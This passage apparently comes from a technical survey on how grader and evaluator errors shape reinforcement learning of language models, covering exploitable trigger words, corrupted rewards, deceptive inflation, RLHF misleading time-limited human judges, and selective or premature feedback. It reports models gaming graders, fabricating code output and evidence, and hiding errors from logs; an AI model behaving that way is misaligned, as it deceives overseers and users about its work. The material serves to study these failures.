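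The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because graders with the same J can produce different values of σ. When about 13% of answers are right, a grader with an FNR of 0.7 accepts about 4% of all rollouts, and σ is about 0.19. A grader with an FPR of 0.7 accepts about 74%, and σ is about 0.44. Dividing by the smaller σ gives right answers a larger lead with the first grader. This calculation assumes large groups; in groups of eight, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. For tasks that the model mostly gets right, the formula instead predicts a larger lead with the grader that makes false positives, so false positives are not always worse than false negatives.

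### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the task or the rollout, such as its format or a particular word. The model can change how often that feature appears, so the error rates can change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when they do.

They chose a task with exact answers, adding and subtracting decimals (such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756), so they could track the true reward throughout. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. In each experiment, they built one fault into an otherwise correct grader. Some faults were random. Others rejected right answers that contained a common formatting code, accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one, or accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. The table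 gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved on a single try after training.

| Grader used in training | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting code | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
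| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly but ends near the level a correct grader would produce. OLMo, however, was still well short of that level with a grader that rejected half of its right answers. In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stops too early. With the grader that accepted near misses, the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the full reward, so the model had little left to learn from. In a collapse, training destroys ability the model already had.

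The two trigger words had such different effects because the models learned a different way of answering for each. They learned to open with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic, mostly correctly. They learned to get "python" into an answer by writing code, which they could not run, and then making up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a correct grader would have given to all the rollouts that contain the trigger. In a group with two right answers out of eight, a trigger that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, the average of +1.73 and −0.58. If the trigger appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

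To see whether this number predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo many more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
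| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tended to appear with right answers became more common as those answers did, and the true reward reached a plateau whether the phrase was common or fairly rare at the start. Phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over instead of answering. Rarer phrases of this kind tended to disappear. A plausible explanation is that right answers without the phrase become common before the model has produced the phrase often enough for training to reinforce it. The evidence for this pattern is one run per phrase, on one model and one task.

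The main outcomes were more robust and held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, though one plateau began to decline slightly under one of the other algorithms.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

The J analysis treats the error rates as fixed. That is correct for random errors, but training can raise the rate of an exploitable error. Suppose 20% of a policy's rollouts are right and accepted, 2% are wrong but contain a trigger that makes the grader accept them, and 78% are wrong and rejected. The FPR is 2/80, or 2.5%, and J is 0.975, which looks excellent. Now suppose training increases both kinds of accepted rollout by the same factor until no rejected ones are left. About 91% of rollouts are then right and 9% are wrong. Every remaining wrong answer contains the trigger, so the FPR is 100%, J is zero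 and learning stops.

J still describes each moment of this run correctly. But its value at the start predicted steady progress towards 100% and did not show that the few accepted errors had a common cause.

Egashira and colleagues found several cases where the grader's initial error rates were misleading about the results of training. When they made the grader accept near misses only above or only below the right answer, the initial FPR fell because the grader accepted a smaller range of wrong answers. Yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed the model's estimates to one side. A grader that rejected right answers in English had an initial FNR near 100% but only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

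The same fault can also ruin one model's training without affecting another's. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so a grader fault that rewarded answers containing the word had no effect on it. A fault's effect also depends on how reliably its trigger works. When the grader accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models no longer exploited the fault.

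A builder therefore needs to read the wrong answers a grader accepts as well as count them. Knowing that the grader accepted two off-by-one answers because both were large numbers is more useful than knowing that its false positive rate is 1%. If the accepted wrong answers share a feature, the builder can check how often the untrained model produces that feature and whether it usually appears with right or wrong work. This is only a guide, since a model may find a trigger that was not in the sample.

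### What the rewards alone cannot reveal

The theory of unreliable rewards is older than RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that observes a reward in each state it visits, which may differ from the true reward. The paper measures the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than it would with the best possible behaviour.

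Their first result is that, if any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can learn the true reward. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent cannot tell the two apart and behaves identically in both, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. In the worst case, every agent's regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

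A low error rate in the rewards doesn't guarantee good results once an agent can seek out the errors. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments where the agent can move freely, good states are plentiful and at most two states have corrupt rewards. An ordinary agent settles in the state with the highest observed reward, which may be a corrupt one. If any of ten states could be corrupt, the agent can miss out on 0.9 of a possible reward of 1 at every step. An agent that tries to infer the true reward can do just as badly, because nothing it observes distinguishes a corrupt state from a very good one. These results describe the worst case and don't predict how agents will usually perform.

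Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied when training reward rises while correctness falls. They showed that the information available during RLVR is not, in general, enough to detect when the grader accepts wrong answers. Reward can rise because the model is improving or because it has found a trigger for these errors, and telling the two apart requires evidence about correctness from outside the grader.

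### How training can tolerate many errors

Grading errors looked much less dangerous in other experiments. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which corresponds to a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped all the rewards in up to 15% of groups, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of a run without flips. Flipping 10% of rewards individually lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

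Zhang tested natural errors instead of artificial ones. The study used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests for each of the same tasks. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as grader and another with the extended tests, keeping the 250 tasks, the random seeds and the 400 training steps the same. The main comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and five seeds. Zhang preregistered it, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before seeing the results.

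Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. On tasks outside the training set, scored with the extended tests, models trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, half the loss Zhang had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

The weak tests rewarded some bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests and judged about 48% to be wrong. Many of the others failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extended tests. But the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training. Longer runs of 800 steps on two other small models showed no growth either, though the analysis for one of them was too weak to rule growth out.

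The untrained models already produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs, so Zhang argues that the tests selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. Zhang's result probably differs from that of the "python" experiment because a wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task usually doesn't help on the next, whereas a magic word works on every task. Zhang's models were small and the tasks were short, so the result does not show that leaky tests are safe for larger models that might find a more general trick.

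The check before training predicted where false positives would appear. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. It was much less useful for predicting damage. In the Qwen runs, performance on flagged tasks outside the training set improved 1.6 points less with the original tests than with the extended ones, but in a second model family it improved more with the original tests.

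### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible if we distinguish between kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, and how much they reduce accuracy depends on the model, the length of training and the penalty for drifting. Systematic errors that the policy cannot turn into reward tend to cause limited or gradual damage. For example, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Exploitable errors can stop or reverse learning, even if they are rare at first.

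This explanation also holds for graders whose faults nobody planted. In one experiment with a language model as judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The other five did not collapse, even with the same model and judge, so the effect of a fault depends partly on whether the policy happens to find it.

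One set of results seems to contradict the J analysis altogether. Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer have a J of zero and should teach nothing. Yet random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

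- Training algorithms usually clip each update to limit how far it can change a token's probability. Clipping may favour what the model already tends to do, and this model already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.
- The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
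- The effect may depend on the strength of the model. The researchers who favour this view calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a signal, and report gains on some models outside the Qwen family.

The studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping, so the dispute is still open. Whichever explanation is right, the contamination evidence means that a higher score on an old benchmark may be weak evidence about the reward. A builder can guard against this by running a control with random rewards and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

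The dispute matters more because so much of the evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grading errors in long tasks where an agent uses tools. Audits show that the graders for these tasks can be fooled, but not how often training will teach a model to fool them.

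## Finding what the feedback leaves out

Long agent tasks are hard to grade partly because the grader doesn't see most of the work. A person rating a coding agent usually sees a log and a summary, not every command the agent ran. This selective feedback can lead training to reward work that looks better than it is. The learner's feedback is selective too, because it observes the outcome of an action only if it takes that action. If the learner stops trying an option too early, it tends to keep underestimating that option.

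### How an evaluator's guesses become rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF in which the policy sees the full state of a computer but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator infers from that part what probably happened and judges the rollout on that basis.

Suppose an agent has to install some software. The installer prints nothing when it succeeds and an error message when it fails, but the agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. A working installation is worth +1 to the user and a failed one −1. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded and a 20% chance that it failed silently. The empty log therefore looks worth

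0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6

A visible failure looks worth −1. Hiding the error makes the result look 1.6 better, and the software is still broken.

In general, let G(s) be the return of a rollout s, meaning its total true reward, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability the evaluator gives to rollout s′ after seeing the observations o. The return as it looks to the evaluator is

G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | observations from s) × G(s′)

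Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators compare pairs of rollouts and tend to choose the one with the higher apparent return, more reliably when the difference is larger. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns the apparent return, G_obs, instead of the true return, G (up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy). Training then raises the average G_obs.

A rollout's overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Its underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise. To see both in the same example, suppose the agent can also switch on a long log that proves a success but takes the user time to read, a loss of 0.2.

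| What happened | True return | Looks worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, empty log | +1.0 | +0.6 | 0.4 too low |
| Failure, error in the log | −1.0 | −1.0 | None |
| Failure, error hidden | −1.0 | +0.6 | 1.6 too high |
| Success, long log | +0.8 | +0.8 | None |

If half of all installations succeed, normal logging appears to be worth −0.2 on average, long logs −0.1 and hiding errors +0.6, so training favours hiding errors. If every installation succeeds, long logs appear best, at +0.8 against +0.6, although normal logging is worth more to the user.

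### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and the long log "overjustification". A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if its average overestimation error and apparent return are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and true return are both lower. Their everyday example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which informs the supervisor well but leaves no time to plan the next step.

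This definition of "deceptive" depends only on what happens to the evaluator's estimates and to the apparent return, so it does not require an intention to deceive.

Their main theorem compares the policy that is best by apparent return with the policy that is best by true return. If neither policy is best by both measures, the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. By the definitions of the two errors, for any policy,

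average apparent return = average true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

The selected policy has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return. The two error terms account for the difference, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is called overjustification.

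The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observations, that training finds the best policy for a reward model that has seen unlimited comparisons, and that the evaluator's belief doesn't depend on which policy is producing the rollouts. It relies heavily on the last assumption, because an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would be right on average. If the agent hides every error and half of its installations fail, such an evaluator would value an empty log at 0, not +0.6. But a policy changes throughout training, so what an evaluator learned about empty logs from earlier versions may be out of date.

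The theory also leaves out anything the agent tells the evaluator directly. A coding agent that writes its own summary chooses part of what the evaluator reads, which gives it another way to raise the apparent return. The theorem doesn't give the size of the errors, which depends on the task and the evaluator.

### Why suspicion alone does not solve the problem

Telling evaluators to be more suspicious of an empty log may not be enough. The main example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows how suspicious they would have to be and what the drawbacks would be.

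An agent installs graphics drivers, worth +1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts a further penalty r, because users dislike finding out later. A successful installation always leaves a message here, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA means either that the agent never tried or that it hid a failure. Let p be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth 1 − p(5 + r), and a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding looks better whenever

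p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, evaluators must be more than 83% sure that silence conceals a failure before training stops favouring concealment.

That much suspicion penalises agents that did the right thing. When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing successfully, the agent should install the drivers and stop. The log then doesn't mention CUDA, so a suspicious evaluator gives it a low score. Training therefore favours trying to install CUDA, even though the attempt will probably fail, because the evaluator scores a visible failure higher than a log with no mention of CUDA. If the chance of success is above zero but below a third, standard RLHF doesn't lead to the right choice at any level of suspicion.

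Lang and colleagues confirmed this in very small simulations with an artificial evaluator and r = 1. They added a second task, in which the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. If the evaluator sees nothing about NumPy, either it installed without producing any output or the agent skipped it. The researchers compared standard RLHF with a version that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs when inferring the reward from the comparisons.

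| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's reading of silence | Standard RLHF | With the evaluator's view modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly and usually fails | Stops, which is best |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs with normal logs, which is best |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with long logs | Installs with normal logs, which is best |

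Modelling the evaluator's view led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the other because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The comparisons determine only the average value of those two kinds of success, so a learned reward can overvalue the kind with suppressed errors and still fit every comparison perfectly. The 10% CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

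The method also requires knowing what evaluators believe. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned reward, provided the comparisons leave no ambiguity. But the simulation used the exact beliefs of an artificial evaluator, whereas real people differ from one another and don't form beliefs about the complete state of a computer. The results are a proof of concept, far from ready for a builder to apply to a coding agent.

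### Measuring the gap between the usual view and the full record

The two error definitions are more practical than the method for correcting them. A builder can have one group of evaluators score a sample of rollouts from the usual view, such as the log and the summary, and a second group score the same rollouts from the full record, including every command and every changed file. For each rollout, the builder subtracts the full-record score from the usual score, then averages the positive and negative differences separately. If half the rollouts look 0.5 too good and half look 0.5 too bad, a single average would be zero and hide both errors.

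This also works for automated graders. A test suite that doesn't check the database gives the same score whether or not the program has damaged it, as if someone had assumed there was no damage. When the builder compares that score with a full inspection, the damage shows up as overestimation. The comparison is worth repeating during training because the policy may learn to produce more of whatever the usual checks miss.

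It also helps to look for different events that produce identical records, as the two kinds of successful CUDA installation do. Adding evaluators or comparisons cannot distinguish such events unless the contents of the record also change.

### Evaluators who have too little time to check

An evaluator can also have all the necessary information but too little time to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to such evaluators.

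The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each of two tasks, reading and programming. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. It earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

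Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
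|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any setting. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in acceptance did not come from easier questions.

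The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the official ones. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely more on their tests. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing and its arguments were less often self-contradictory.

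After RLHF, the evaluators also reported full confidence in more of the wrong answers they accepted. The payment scheme discouraged them from answering "unsure", so those figures aren't true probabilities, but the increase still matters here. RLHF had made people overconfident about the model's work, which is separate from whether the model's own confidence had changed.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, meaning the correct answer or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

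### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on these results but ended up disputing them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the code for the reading task gave the reward models the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not check it against the story. The code also cut off the policy's copy of each story so early that, they estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they re-ran the original training, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

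They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could read the full story and giving that story to both the reward model and the policy. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the story from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, accuracy barely rose above chance. Because accuracy did not fall as the training reward rose, they no longer counted the result as reward hacking. It would still count under the wider definition, which includes any rise in training reward without a rise in true reward.

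Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to simulate real supervision, because people with limited time can't check long sources. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

The first argument has some merit, because a reward model without the story is an extreme case of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. But the policy didn't have the story either, whereas Lang and colleagues assume that the policy can see everything. Without the story, the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, so arguing more persuasively was about the only way left to earn more reward. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, but they are poor evidence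 of how often a well-built RLHF pipeline would have that effect, or how strongly.

The challenge is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect in that task. They also accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions.

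The incentive is easy to see with citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that raters can tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced by checking the citations, a laborious step that preference collection skips. A builder who wants to avoid rewarding invented references needs a grader that can check them. The dispute over the reading task suggests also checking whether the policy has access to the sources it needs to answer honestly.

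### Options that a learner gives up too soon

A learner can end up with biased beliefs even when the grader sees everything and scores it correctly. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and never again sits on any stove, even a cold one.

Suppose a risky option pays +1 or −1 equally often, so its true average is 0. A learner tries it once. If the first result is a loss, the learner drops the option for good, and if it is a win, the learner tries again. After two rounds there are three possible histories:

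| First round | Second round | Probability | Average seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Not tried | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |

The average estimate is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25, even though every payoff was accurate and each learner averaged what it saw. Learners who were lucky at first went on to find out that the option was less good than it seemed, but those who were unlucky never found out that it was better than it seemed.

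More experience makes the average estimate worse. If the learners who won the first round continue for n rounds in total, the average estimate across all learners is −½ + 1/(2n). It is −0.45 after ten rounds and approaches −0.5 as n grows, because the extra rounds correct only the estimates that were too high. If the alternative is a safe option with a reward of 0, learners lose nothing on average by avoiding the risky option here. But if the risky option won 60% of the time, its average reward would be +0.2, and 40% of learners would still abandon it after one try.

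Denrell and March conclude that learning from one's own successes creates a bias against risky and new options. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias but also means sticking longer with options that really are bad.

Learners rarely avoid an option completely, but *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that sampling it less after bad results is enough to bias their estimates downward. In one example, payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner samples two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time, because the later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about +0.17. If they average −1, it is −2/3.

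Denrell proves that this holds for any distribution of payoffs, as long as the learner takes more samples after better first results. If the learner instead takes more samples after worse results, the bias reverses and the final average is too high. An engineer measuring a model could introduce this upward bias by running a few trials of each task and adding more only where the first ones went badly. The extra trials would correct scores that were low by chance but not scores that were high by chance.

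Careful reasoning helps only partly. Learners who start with correct prior beliefs and update them by the rules of probability are right on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow bell curves, most of them still end up below the average, offset by a smaller number who end up well above it.

### Why this matters for a policy

A policy trained with GRPO doesn't store an estimate of each option's value, so Denrell's results don't apply to it directly. But a similar effect can occur because training changes how likely the policy is to choose each option. Suppose a coding model usually edits a program straight away and only rarely writes a test first. In one group of eight rollouts, two of the usual attempts pass, and the only attempt that wrote a test first fails. That rollout gets an advantage of −0.58, so the model writes a test first even less often, even if doing so would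 succeed more often over many tries. If that attempt had passed, the model would have used the method more, and later groups would have revealed its actual success rate.

On average, the updates still favour the better method, but a few unlucky early results can make it so rare that the policy hardly ever samples it again. A penalty for drifting from the starting model should help, for the same reason that slower learning helps in Denrell and March's account.

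Selective feedback could make an agent underconfident rather than overconfident. Suppose an agent may decline tasks and learns to predict its own success only from the tasks it attempts. If it is too optimistic about some kind of task, it tries, fails and corrects its estimate. But if it is too pessimistic, it declines and gets no correction, so its remaining errors are mostly underconfidence about tasks it avoids. Similarly, the hiring manager with the worthless test was too sure of the test but probably too pessimistic about the applicants it had ruled out.

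### How people fill in missing outcomes

People don't always treat the outcomes they see as the whole record. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin and colleagues tested how people learn to make decisions when feedback is selective. Contrary to a common worry, selective feedback did not hurt participants' performance. They used their general knowledge of the task to reconstruct the record, rather than just storing the outcomes they saw.

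A thesis on the same idea, *Human Rationality Observing or Inferring Reality*, reports that when people's own choices limit which outcomes they see, storing guesses in place of the missing outcomes makes their estimates too conservative. Suppose a bank officer approves 40 of 100 loan applications, and 30 of those borrowers repay. Of the 60 applicants the officer refused, 30 would also have repaid, so the true share of good applicants is 60%. The officer will estimate 75% if they count only the approved loans, and 30% if they remember every refusal as a bad loan avoided.

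The same missing data can therefore produce an estimate that is too high or too low, depending on what the learner assumes about the missing cases. This may also explain why performance stayed good in the experiments. A learner who assumes that refused cases would have gone badly can still make good decisions if most of them would have, even though the learner's estimate of how many good cases exist is wrong.

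Other experiments also fail to support a general link between missing feedback and overconfidence. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (2019), people did equally well on tasks with and without feedback, but without it they underestimated how well they had done. Fischhoff and Slovic's participants, by contrast, were overconfident on most tasks even when they saw no labels. The 2019 study measured overall ratings of ability and choices between tasks, whereas Fischhoff and Slovic measured the probability people gave to each answer being right.

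### When a reward is missing altogether

Standard reinforcement learning theory describes an environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to a reward and a next state. It normally assumes that the agent sees every reward. In 2024, Parisi and colleagues introduced monitored Markov decision processes, which drop that assumption. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that the agent learns about the environment's reward through a monitor, which at each step shows it either a number or a signal that the reward is unobservable.

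The agent still has to raise the environment's reward, whether or not the monitor displays it, and its actions can affect what the monitor displays. For example, a robot might have to press a button to see its scores. Pressing the button takes time and earns nothing, so an agent that considers only the immediate reward would never press it and may never learn which behaviour is best.

An unobservable reward is different from a reward of zero. In a game that gives points only at the end, the zeros along the way are accurate feedback. In practice, whether the agent sees a reward can depend on chance and on what the agent did earlier. This makes the problem more general than the usual picture of RLHF, in which people provide either all of the rewards or none of them, according to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

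One solution is to learn a model of the rewards from the steps where the monitor shows them and use it to predict the rest. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that the original version had to observe the reward for every combination of state and action. A model that generalizes from similar cases needs fewer observations, but its predictions may be wrong for cases the monitor never covers. If the agent can never observe any reward, the paper calls the problem hopeless.

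Training software has to deal with missing rewards too, and an arbitrary choice can decide what the policy learns. Suppose a grader scores four of a group's eight rollouts, passing two and failing two, and runs out of time on the other four. If the software records every missing score as 0, the advantages under GRPO depend on which numbers stand for a pass and a failure:

| Scoring | Pass | Failure | No grade, recorded as 0 |
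|---|---|---|---|
| Pass = 1, failure = 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Pass = 0, failure = −1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

Scoring passes and failures as 1 and 0 would be equivalent to scoring them as 0 and −1 if every rollout had a grade. When a grade is missing, the first system counts the rollout as a failure and the second counts it as a pass. If long rollouts are the ones that run out of time, a policy trained under the first system learns to avoid long work, while a policy trained under the second can learn to make its work too long to grade. Leaving ungraded rollouts out of the calculation gives passes +1 and failures −1 under either system, but the policy then learns nothing from half of its attempts.

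## Checking whether rewards arrive before the consequences

A grader can also score rollouts too early, even if it scores every one. If it scores a program today, it cannot count damage that will appear next month. A fuller log would not help, because the damage has not happened yet.

People use "delayed feedback" for two situations with different effects. A late reward is based on the true outcome but takes a long time to reach the learner. A premature reward comes before anyone knows the outcome, so it reflects the grader's prediction of success. Late rewards mainly make learning slow and noisy, while premature rewards can teach a policy to make its work look promising.

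### Why a premature reward can favour looking good

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a crash by repairing the cause or by suppressing the error. After a month, 80% of the repaired programs still work, but only 40% of those with suppressed errors do. On the first day, a reviewer expects only 70% of the repairs to last, because they changed a lot of code. The reviewer expects 90% of the programs with suppressed errors to keep working, because they now run without showing errors.

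| Reward | Repair | Suppression | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature: the reviewer's prediction | 0.7 | 0.9 | Suppression |
| Late: 1 if the program works after a month, otherwise 0 | 0.8 on average | 0.4 on average | Repair |

The late reward is noisy. In a group of four repairs and four suppressions, the suppressions will have more successes about 5% of the time, and the update will then favour the worse method. Most other groups favour repairs, so further training corrects the error. With the premature reward, every such group favours suppression, so further training reinforces it.

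Premature rewards are not always harmful. If the reviewer had predicted 0.8 and 0.4, training would have favoured repairs, with less noise than if it had waited for the outcomes. But the policy may learn to raise the prediction without improving the outcome.

Delaying a reward until the consequences appear may not help if training ignores everything after a certain point. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with learning from fixed records, points out that cutting off returns assumes that later consequences don't matter to the decision. Discounting has a similar effect. Many algorithms multiply a reward by a factor such as 0.99 for each step into the future, so a penalty for damage 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of its original value.

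### How one final score reaches every step

Credit assignment means working out which actions caused an outcome. Standard GRPO doesn't do this within a rollout, so even the useless steps of a successful rollout get a positive advantage. *InT* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which training suppresses correct steps because a later mistake made the rollout fail. These errors become more serious in long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one wrong command on turn 3 makes such a rollout fail, dozens of correct later actions can get a negative advantage.

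Averaging over many rollouts corrects some of these errors, but long tasks leave less to average. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the task:

| Steps in the task | Success rate | Groups of eight with any success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 8% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% |

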